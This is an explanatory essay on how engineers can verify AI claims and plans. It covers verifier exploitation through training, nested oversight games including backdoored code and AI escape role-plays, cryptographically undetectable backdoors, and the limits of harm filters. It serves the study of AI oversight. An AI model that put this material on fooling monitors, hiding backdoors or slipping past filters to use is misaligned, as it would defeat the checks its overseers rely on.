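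Designers can limit what the verifier reveals by having it give details only when needed. In one of Dwork and colleagues' methods from 2015, an analyst has a training set and the verifier keeps a separate secret set. If a result is about the same on both, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the verifier releases the result from the secret set with some random error added. If the secret set has n examples, the verifier can use it to answer exponentially many questions in n, provided fewer than about n² of them reveal a disagreement.

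Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a weaker guarantee for competition scoreboards. Only the score of each team's best submission so far has to be accurate, which avoids the limits on answering every question accurately. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the protection fails if a competitor can open unlimited accounts. The method also needs a lot of test data. The paper estimates that a scoreboard error of 0.01 takes a million test items.

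### Training as a search

This kind of search can happen without the AI intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. Both the human debaters in the 2020 physics experiments and the trained models in a study that Carro and colleagues cite learned to exploit weaknesses in their judges.

Developers can reduce the pressure to exploit a verifier's mistakes by keeping some checks out of training and using them only on finished models. Suppose half of finished models are unsafe, and a check passes 95% of the safe ones and 5% of the unsafe ones. Then 5% of the models that pass are unsafe. But if developers train every model until it passes, and training removes the warning signs without making any model safer, half of the models that pass are unsafe. This is the worst case, since training against the check might also make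 some models safer.

Keeping the check separate from training only partly solves the problem, because developers usually change their methods when a model fails. If they try ten methods and keep the one that passes, they are still searching for something the check accepts. This search is much weaker than training against the check, because ten pass-or-fail results carry at most ten bits, whereas a million training steps with a one-bit reward can carry a million.

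### Which side gains more from capability?

A more capable AI should be better at finding mistakes, but a more capable verifier should make fewer of them. Engels and colleagues measured both effects in four games between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. Every model they tested received one rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating E_G beats an adversary with rating E_H with probability

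1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated equal to its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. These ratings measure skill at one game, so the researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then estimated how quickly each skill improves as general ability rises, allowing for a minimum level needed to play and a maximum beyond which further ability doesn't help.

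| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Adversaries improve much faster | 10.0% |
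| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-play | Overseers improve, adversaries barely do | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Suppose the first overseer and the final adversary are equally good at a game, even though the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. A single check then succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed with probability 58%. With two models in between, each of the three checks succeeds 82% of the time, but the probability that all succeed falls to 56%. The percentages in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

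These figures are rough extrapolations. The tested models spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and the projections assume that both sides keep improving and that the steps are independent. The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. For the same reason, Debate is an exception to the claim in a shorter online account, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, that success falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

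The adversaries were also following instructions to deceive, and some of their improvement was unrelated to deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better than weaker ones at writing working faults, but no better at hiding those faults from the overseer.

Also, the adversary in that game submitted one working fault and couldn't use the overseer's verdicts to improve it, so the 10.0% doesn't account for an adversary that uses verdicts to guide its search. On the other hand, the overseers had no proof systems or other checks with a guaranteed error rate.

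Engels and colleagues also consider the case where oversight has to succeed repeatedly and a single failure would mean permanent loss of control. If each round has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 rounds.

### Limits on attempts and penalties for lies

The engineer could allow only a few attempts. With a false-pass rate of 1 in 10,000, ten attempts have about a 0.1% chance of getting a false claim accepted. The limit has to cover every copy of the AI and every slightly altered version of a claim. Otherwise it would presumably fail in the same way as a scoreboard that allows unlimited accounts. The engineer also needs a safe default, since an honest AI may use up its attempts without producing an acceptable plan. The limit gives little protection if the AI can search for mistakes elsewhere first, for example by practising on its own copy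 of the verifier.

Penalties could deter the AI from trying at all. Suppose an accepted lie is worth G to the AI, a detected lie costs it L, and a lie passes with probability p. On average, lying doesn't pay if

pG < (1 − p)L.

If a lie has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, a penalty slightly larger than a ten-thousandth of the gain is enough to deter the AI. If the AI has found a lie that passes nine times in ten, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. If the lie always passes, no penalty will deter the AI.

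The prospect of a penalty must also affect the AI's behavior, and the engineer must still be able to impose the penalty. She may be unable to if the lie lets the AI escape her control. In training, developers can lower a model's reward when they detect a lie, but this trains the model to avoid lies they can detect, which may not be the same as training it to tell the truth.

The strictest penalty is to shut the AI down after its first false claim. A prover that has a 63% chance of success over 10,000 attempts has only a 1 in 10,000 chance if the first rejection ends the search. However, the engineer would have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. If an honest AI submits a flawed plan one time in 100, this rule would shut it down after about 100 plans on average. The verifier can also reject correct answers by mistake. In Amit and colleagues' experiment, punishing every rejection would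 mostly have punished correct answers.

### Checks with a known false-pass rate

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes counting only checks with a proven limit on how often a false claim can pass. For example, suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists all 100 requirements the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If there is a clash, she has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking a requirement that fails, whatever the AI says.

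She may misread the records, so suppose she carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. She needs 332 passes in a row to bring the maximum probability of a false claim passing every check below 5%. She can ask other questions as well, but they don't count towards the 332.

Such a long review can also reject true claims. If every misreading made a check fail, an honest AI with a perfect schedule would almost never pass all 332 checks. The method works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. For instance, to verify the product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compare the results. Any wrong product fails this test with probability at least one half.

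In the paper's example, a person who checks a claim by redoing the matrix multiplication would accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time, because people make mistakes in long calculations. A person who instead runs five random checks would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91% of the time. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and the comparison would change if direct multiplication were easier.

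The guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If the AI can keep submitting new false claims, and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 14 will pass with probability 51%. The engineer can prevent this by allowing a 2.5% risk on the first review, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Each new submission then adds about one check for the matrices, but about 77 for the schedule. (This extension is an inference; the researchers don't analyse repeated submissions.)

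The limit on human error is the hardest number to justify. It has to hold at every stage of the review, even if the AI gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder. Nobody has yet tested whether people can perform these checks that reliably.

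## Tasks and actions with no known efficient check

The random test for matrix products catches any wrong product at least half the time. For many of the claims an AI might make to the engineer, nobody has a test like that. The obstacles differ, and so does how firmly anyone has established them:

| Kind of claim | Example | Can anyone check it efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| How an arbitrary program behaves | "This program always returns a safe plan" | Proved impossible for all programs at once |
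| That something is absent | "This model has no hidden behaviour" | Impossible in some settings if standard cryptography is secure |
| What will happen | "This equipment will last 30 years" | Proved impossible if the available evidence fits both outcomes |
| Whether open-ended work is good | "This research answers the question" | No protocol known |

The last entry is the weakest kind of limit, since someone could find a protocol next year.

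### Arbitrary programs

A question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a new program that reads another program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. If H answers yes, the new program loops forever, and if H answers no, it stops. H therefore gives the wrong answer when the new program runs on its own code, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

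In 1953, Rice proved that the same is true of almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on which output a program gives for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

For example, suppose the engineer wants to know whether a control program returns a safe plan for every fault. The program might consist of a good controller that starts only after another program, M, has finished. It then returns safe plans if M stops and nothing if M runs forever. A method that answered her question for every control program would therefore solve the halting problem. Even a single case can be very hard. If M searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, she would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

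The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, or about what the program does within a time limit. To find out whether a program blacks out the hospital within its first million steps on a particular input, the engineer can run it in a simulator for that many steps.

### Does Rice's theorem make general AI unverifiable?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier for a general AI can be sound, complete and fast at once, and that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself.

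Real computers have finite memory, and he accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one finite system is safe. But he replies that this search can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and that no algorithm can establish safety across all possible finite systems, by Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem.

The first reply assumes that the verifier works alone, but by IP = PSPACE a prover could help it, if the prover had enough time. The second is correct, but the engineer has one grid and one control system, and doesn't need a certificate that covers every possible computer. (Both answers are inferences from the theorems on interactive proofs.)

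He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether one modification changes its safety status. Because this result concerns all programs, it doesn't establish his conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe.

This doesn't follow. Suppose the rule replaces every program with one that never returns anything, which counts as unsafe. This rule meets all his conditions. The safety status changes exactly when the original program was safe, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. But if the engineer already knows that the original was safe, she can predict the outcome, because the next version is always unsafe. This counterexample is an inference from his definitions. His conclusion holds for some other rules,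 such as one that makes each new version rely on behaviour that had no bearing on safety before.

Even for those rules, the engineer can make the system wait while she checks each new version, so she doesn't have to predict anything. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this takes time and reduces availability. The unchecked period he warns about occurs only if the new version starts work before the check ends, which the wait prevents.

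He also proves that any verifier that checks only a system's outputs on a finite list of inputs, and approves whenever they are all correct, can certify a bad system forever. The bad system behaves well on the listed inputs and badly on all the others. This is a real limitation of test suites, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program and a proof about it.

### Programs that come with proofs

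The engineer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. She can require the AI to supply a proof with each one and reject any program whose proof fails the check. This arrangement is known as proof-carrying code.

Suppose a controller goes through the grid's 5,000 lines in a loop. A counter starts at 5,000, drops by one on each pass and ends the loop at zero. That is a complete proof that the loop stops, and a simple program can check it. The checker can also stay the same when the controllers become more complicated. This is a problem for Gumbau Mezquita's claim that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so just as hard to certify. (The objection is an inference.)

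This rule gives up completeness because, as he points out, the AI can't carry out a safe action if the proof is too long for the verifier to accept. Some safe programs can't be proved safe at all, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The engineer loses nothing important if the AI can find another program that does the same job and has a short proof, but she does if the only good controller is a large neural network that nobody knows how to prove anything useful about.

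### Claims that no better plan exists

The AI may say that its plan is the best available. Sometimes this has a very short proof. Suppose the engineer can restore power to x thousand homes in one district and y thousand in another, and two lines impose the limits

2x + y ≤ 10 and x + 2y ≤ 8.

The AI proposes x = 4 and y = 2, which restores 6,000 homes. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 18, so x + y can't exceed 6, and no plan can restore more homes.

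Every solvable problem with a linear goal and linear limits has such a proof. If the plan sets switches on or off, nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof, and an interactive proof may take the prover too long. An easier option is to accept a plan that is close to the best. If the AI can prove that no plan restores service to more than 6,200 homes, the engineer knows that a plan for 6,000 falls short of the best by at most about 3%.

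### Hidden behaviour in a trained model

Showing that a model contains no backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries some secret mark, is harder. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that if a client pays someone else to train a model, a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. A client who can only send inputs and read outputs can't detect it.

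The signatures keep the backdoor secret because the altered model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and finding such an input without the secret key amounts to forging a signature. If a random input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of revealing the backdoor, a trillion random tests would have about a 3 × 10^−27 chance of finding it.

Their other construction stays hidden even from a client who can read the training data and every number in the finished model. It covers only certain training methods, in which the model learns from randomly chosen combinations of its inputs. The trainer can use the prescribed algorithm and the prescribed data, and tamper only with the random numbers. An interactive proof that the trainer had followed the procedure would therefore not protect the client unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. The client could supply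 those herself. (This application to interactive proofs is an inference.)

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect every backdoor in a classifier. This result doesn't imply that most backdoors are undetectable, or that ordinary training produces undetectable ones.

Here the cryptography protects the attacker. An AI that could forge signatures would undermine the signed answers described earlier, but it could also help the engineer find a backdoor that relied on them. (This is an inference.)

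A client may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on this approach. Suppose, for example, that the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), with all arithmetic modulo some number. The model is right on 99% of inputs, but the client fears that someone has tampered with its answer for x. She picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first, which gives f(x) if both answers are correct.

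Each of the two questions is completely random on its own, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2%, even if x triggers a backdoor. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely. But she needs to know that the correct answers follow such a rule, and nobody knows one for good grid plans or truthful essays.

### Filters outside the model

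Developers often put filters around a language model to block harmful requests and harmful responses. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, both kinds of filter face severe computational barriers if they treat the model as a black box. They conclude that developers can't achieve alignment by leaving judgement to a filter separate from the model.

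The result limits only what filters can guarantee, and a filter may still block most of what people try in practice. The result is more worrying when a capable AI is looking for messages that get through. If the engineer's gate is a filter that checks whatever the AI writes for signs of harm, the result is a reason to distrust it.

The gate could accept a restricted format instead of free text. Many websites make visitors post in a much simpler format than HTML, because it is hard to tell whether a page of arbitrary HTML is harmless. The engineer could likewise accept only a list of switch settings from a fixed menu and test each list against the grid model. This limits what the AI can send, but it also excludes any good idea that doesn't fit the format.

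### Forecasts and long-run effects

A claim about the future can be short and precise but impossible to check yet, because the evidence doesn't exist. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is good for them.

No protocol can get round this if the available evidence fits both outcomes. Suppose equipment of a new design will last 30 years in one possible world and fail after ten in another, and everything that the AI and the engineer can observe today is the same in both. The conversation between them must then go the same way in both worlds, apart from coin tosses, so the engineer accepts the claim with the same probability p in each. Completeness requires p to be at least 1 − c, and soundness requires it to be at most s. It follows that

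c + s ≥ 1.

She could do equally well by tossing a coin. More computing power wouldn't change this, and neither would a second debater. (The argument is elementary, and no source applies it to AI oversight in this form.)

Most forecasts are easier to check than this one, because present evidence favours one outcome. The AI may have noticed a pattern of corrosion in old maintenance records. The engineer can check the records and the calculation, and so verify that a certain model gives the equipment a 90% chance of lasting 30 years. These checks don't show that the model is right about a new design.

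The verifier can also score the AI's forecasts after the event. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the AI believes the probability is 70%, it expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90%, so it does better by reporting what it believes. But she can't score a 30-year forecast until the 30 years have passed. A good record on forecasts for next week is weak evidence that the AI can be trusted, because a hostile AI could be honest every week and lie once about something that matters. And if she rejects a plan, she never learns whether the AI's forecast for it was right.

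A limited trial produces some evidence early. Suppose a new device causes a failure at each substation once every ten years on average. A one-month trial at one substation has less than a 1% chance of revealing a failure, but a one-month trial at 100 substations has a 57% chance. These figures assume that failures are independent and just as likely in the first month as later. A one-month trial will not expose insulation that wears out after eight years, however many substations it covers.

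Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and repairs them afterwards. When evidence arrives late, the engineer may be left with oversight in their sense. That is acceptable if she can reverse the plan, but finding out later doesn't help her much if the damage is permanent.

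### Research judged by people who had already done it

Open-ended work is hard to check for a different reason. All the evidence may be available, but nobody can write down what makes the work good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, an AI agent got the research question, six days, $3,000 in credits to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

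Both reviews were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the necessary engineering, such as debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But they chose small or artificial datasets, gave up on promising ideas too early and drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

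One reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". The agent had no proof that such signals were absent, so its conclusion could be wrong even if every experiment in the paper was genuine.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. They also point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the tool would accept a good paper (completeness, in the terms of proof systems) or just rejects everything. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

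The study is very small. It includes two main runs, two pilot runs and one further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

For the engineer, though, the most important feature of the study is who the judges were. They had spent months on the same questions, and reviewing each paper in depth still took days. This shows that people can judge open-ended work when they have already done the task, which is far from the position of an overseer who couldn't do it. (This is an inference from the study's design.)

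Ordinary expert review takes fewer resources but is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

A partial remedy is to separate the parts that a computer can check. One agent wrote a script that reproduced all of its paper's results, so a reviewer could confirm the numbers without trusting the agent. People could also agree on the datasets and the standard of evidence before the work starts. Whether the question was worth asking, and whether the experiments answer it, would still depend on expert judgement. There is no known protocol for checking those judgements, although nobody has proved that one is impossible.

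### Is checking generally easier than doing?

These cases bear on a wider dispute about how much work people can safely delegate to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth's best guess is that he and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, disagree because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If that were true, Wentworth says, delegation would be viable in some deep and general sense.

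NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems have this property, although people often cite it to support the general claim that checking is easier than doing. The halting problem is a counterexample to that claim in its broadest form, because anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops.

Defenders of delegation reply that an overseer rarely faces this task. If a contractor delivers a program and the client can't tell whether it stops, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. She can also ask for the evidence that the contractor used. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who chose the primes hands them over, the check becomes easy.

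This reply works when the overseer can recognise that she is unsure. An AI that wanted to deceive her would look for programs that seem obviously safe but aren't. If she asks it to try again whenever she has doubts, she will end up with a program that raises no doubts but may still be unsafe.

Criticism from another AI can help. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but can much more easily judge whether something is a bug once a model has pointed it out. Debate is based on this idea, which seems right for most software because a programmer who doubts that a bug is real can ask for a demonstration.

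But confirming a bug is a different task from confirming that a program has none. Even after programmers fix ten bugs that a critic found, an eleventh may remain. The critic's failure to report another bug is good evidence that none remain only if the critic would probably have found and reported one.

Everyday goods support both sides. Most people couldn't build a chair but can tell within a minute whether one is comfortable. The same chair may hold their neck at a bad angle, and they may never connect it with the pain that starts months later. People still gain a great deal from buying chairs instead of making them, so delegation can be worthwhile even when buyers miss some flaws. This is less reassuring for AI oversight, because chair makers seldom search for flaws that buyers can't detect, and a bad chair does far less harm than an AI action that cuts power to a hospital.

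Wei thinks some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, while others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. People can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls a task verifiable if (1) people agree on what a good solution is, (2) they can check solutions quickly, (3) they can check them in large numbers, (4) the check closely tracks quality, and (5) it can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. As evidence, he notes that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark without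 these properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because few people would have measured AI's progress on the other tasks.

If Wei is right, AI will be strongest where people can check its work. This is partly reassuring, but a general system may carry its abilities over to tasks that nobody can check. An AI that has learned to plan by solving thousands of verifiable problems could use the same skill on a 30-year plan for the grid. (The application to oversight is an inference; Wei writes about training.)

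### Declining tasks that nobody can check

The engineer could refuse to use AI for any task without a sound check. With proof-carrying code, she already rejects every program without an acceptable proof, including safe ones.

What this costs depends on what she would gain and what could go wrong. Suppose an unchecked plan brings a benefit B if it is good and does harm H if it is bad, and the probability that it is bad is q. On average, accepting it pays only if

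q < B/(B + H).

If the harm is twice the benefit, she can accept a one-in-three risk. If it is 1,000 times the benefit, the risk q has to be below about 0.1%. She can estimate q from past results if the AI's mistakes are accidental and the tasks are similar. If the AI may be choosing when to deceive her, past results are weak evidence about the next plan. She then has a strong reason to decline when the possible harm is great.

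Having a person approve the AI's decisions is not a substitute for declining. Manheim and Homewood warn that this person may only tick a box in a process that is really automatic. They add that further review can catch a reviewer's slips but can't make up for a lack of understanding. For systems that act too fast for people, such as fuel injectors, engineers rely on strict limits set in advance, which works only if the system is well understood and its job is narrow. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2025 argument by Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems.

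Refusing every task that has no known efficient check would rule out most long-term planning, much scientific research and many everyday uses where a mistake does little harm. Developers who refused would also lose business to those who didn't. Declining a plan is also unsafe when the default outcome is dangerous.

The engineer often doesn't have to give the AI the whole task. She could ask it for ten possible 30-year plans instead of the best one, with load calculations for each that her computer can check, and let the staff choose among them. The AI would still influence the choice by leaving plans out, but she could also ask other people and systems for plans.

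If she declines the AI's help completely, her staff will have to plan the grid's next 30 years. Their forecasts would be no easier to verify than the AI's and might well be less accurate. The argument for preferring them is that her staff are much less likely to have searched through millions of plans for one whose faults she would miss.
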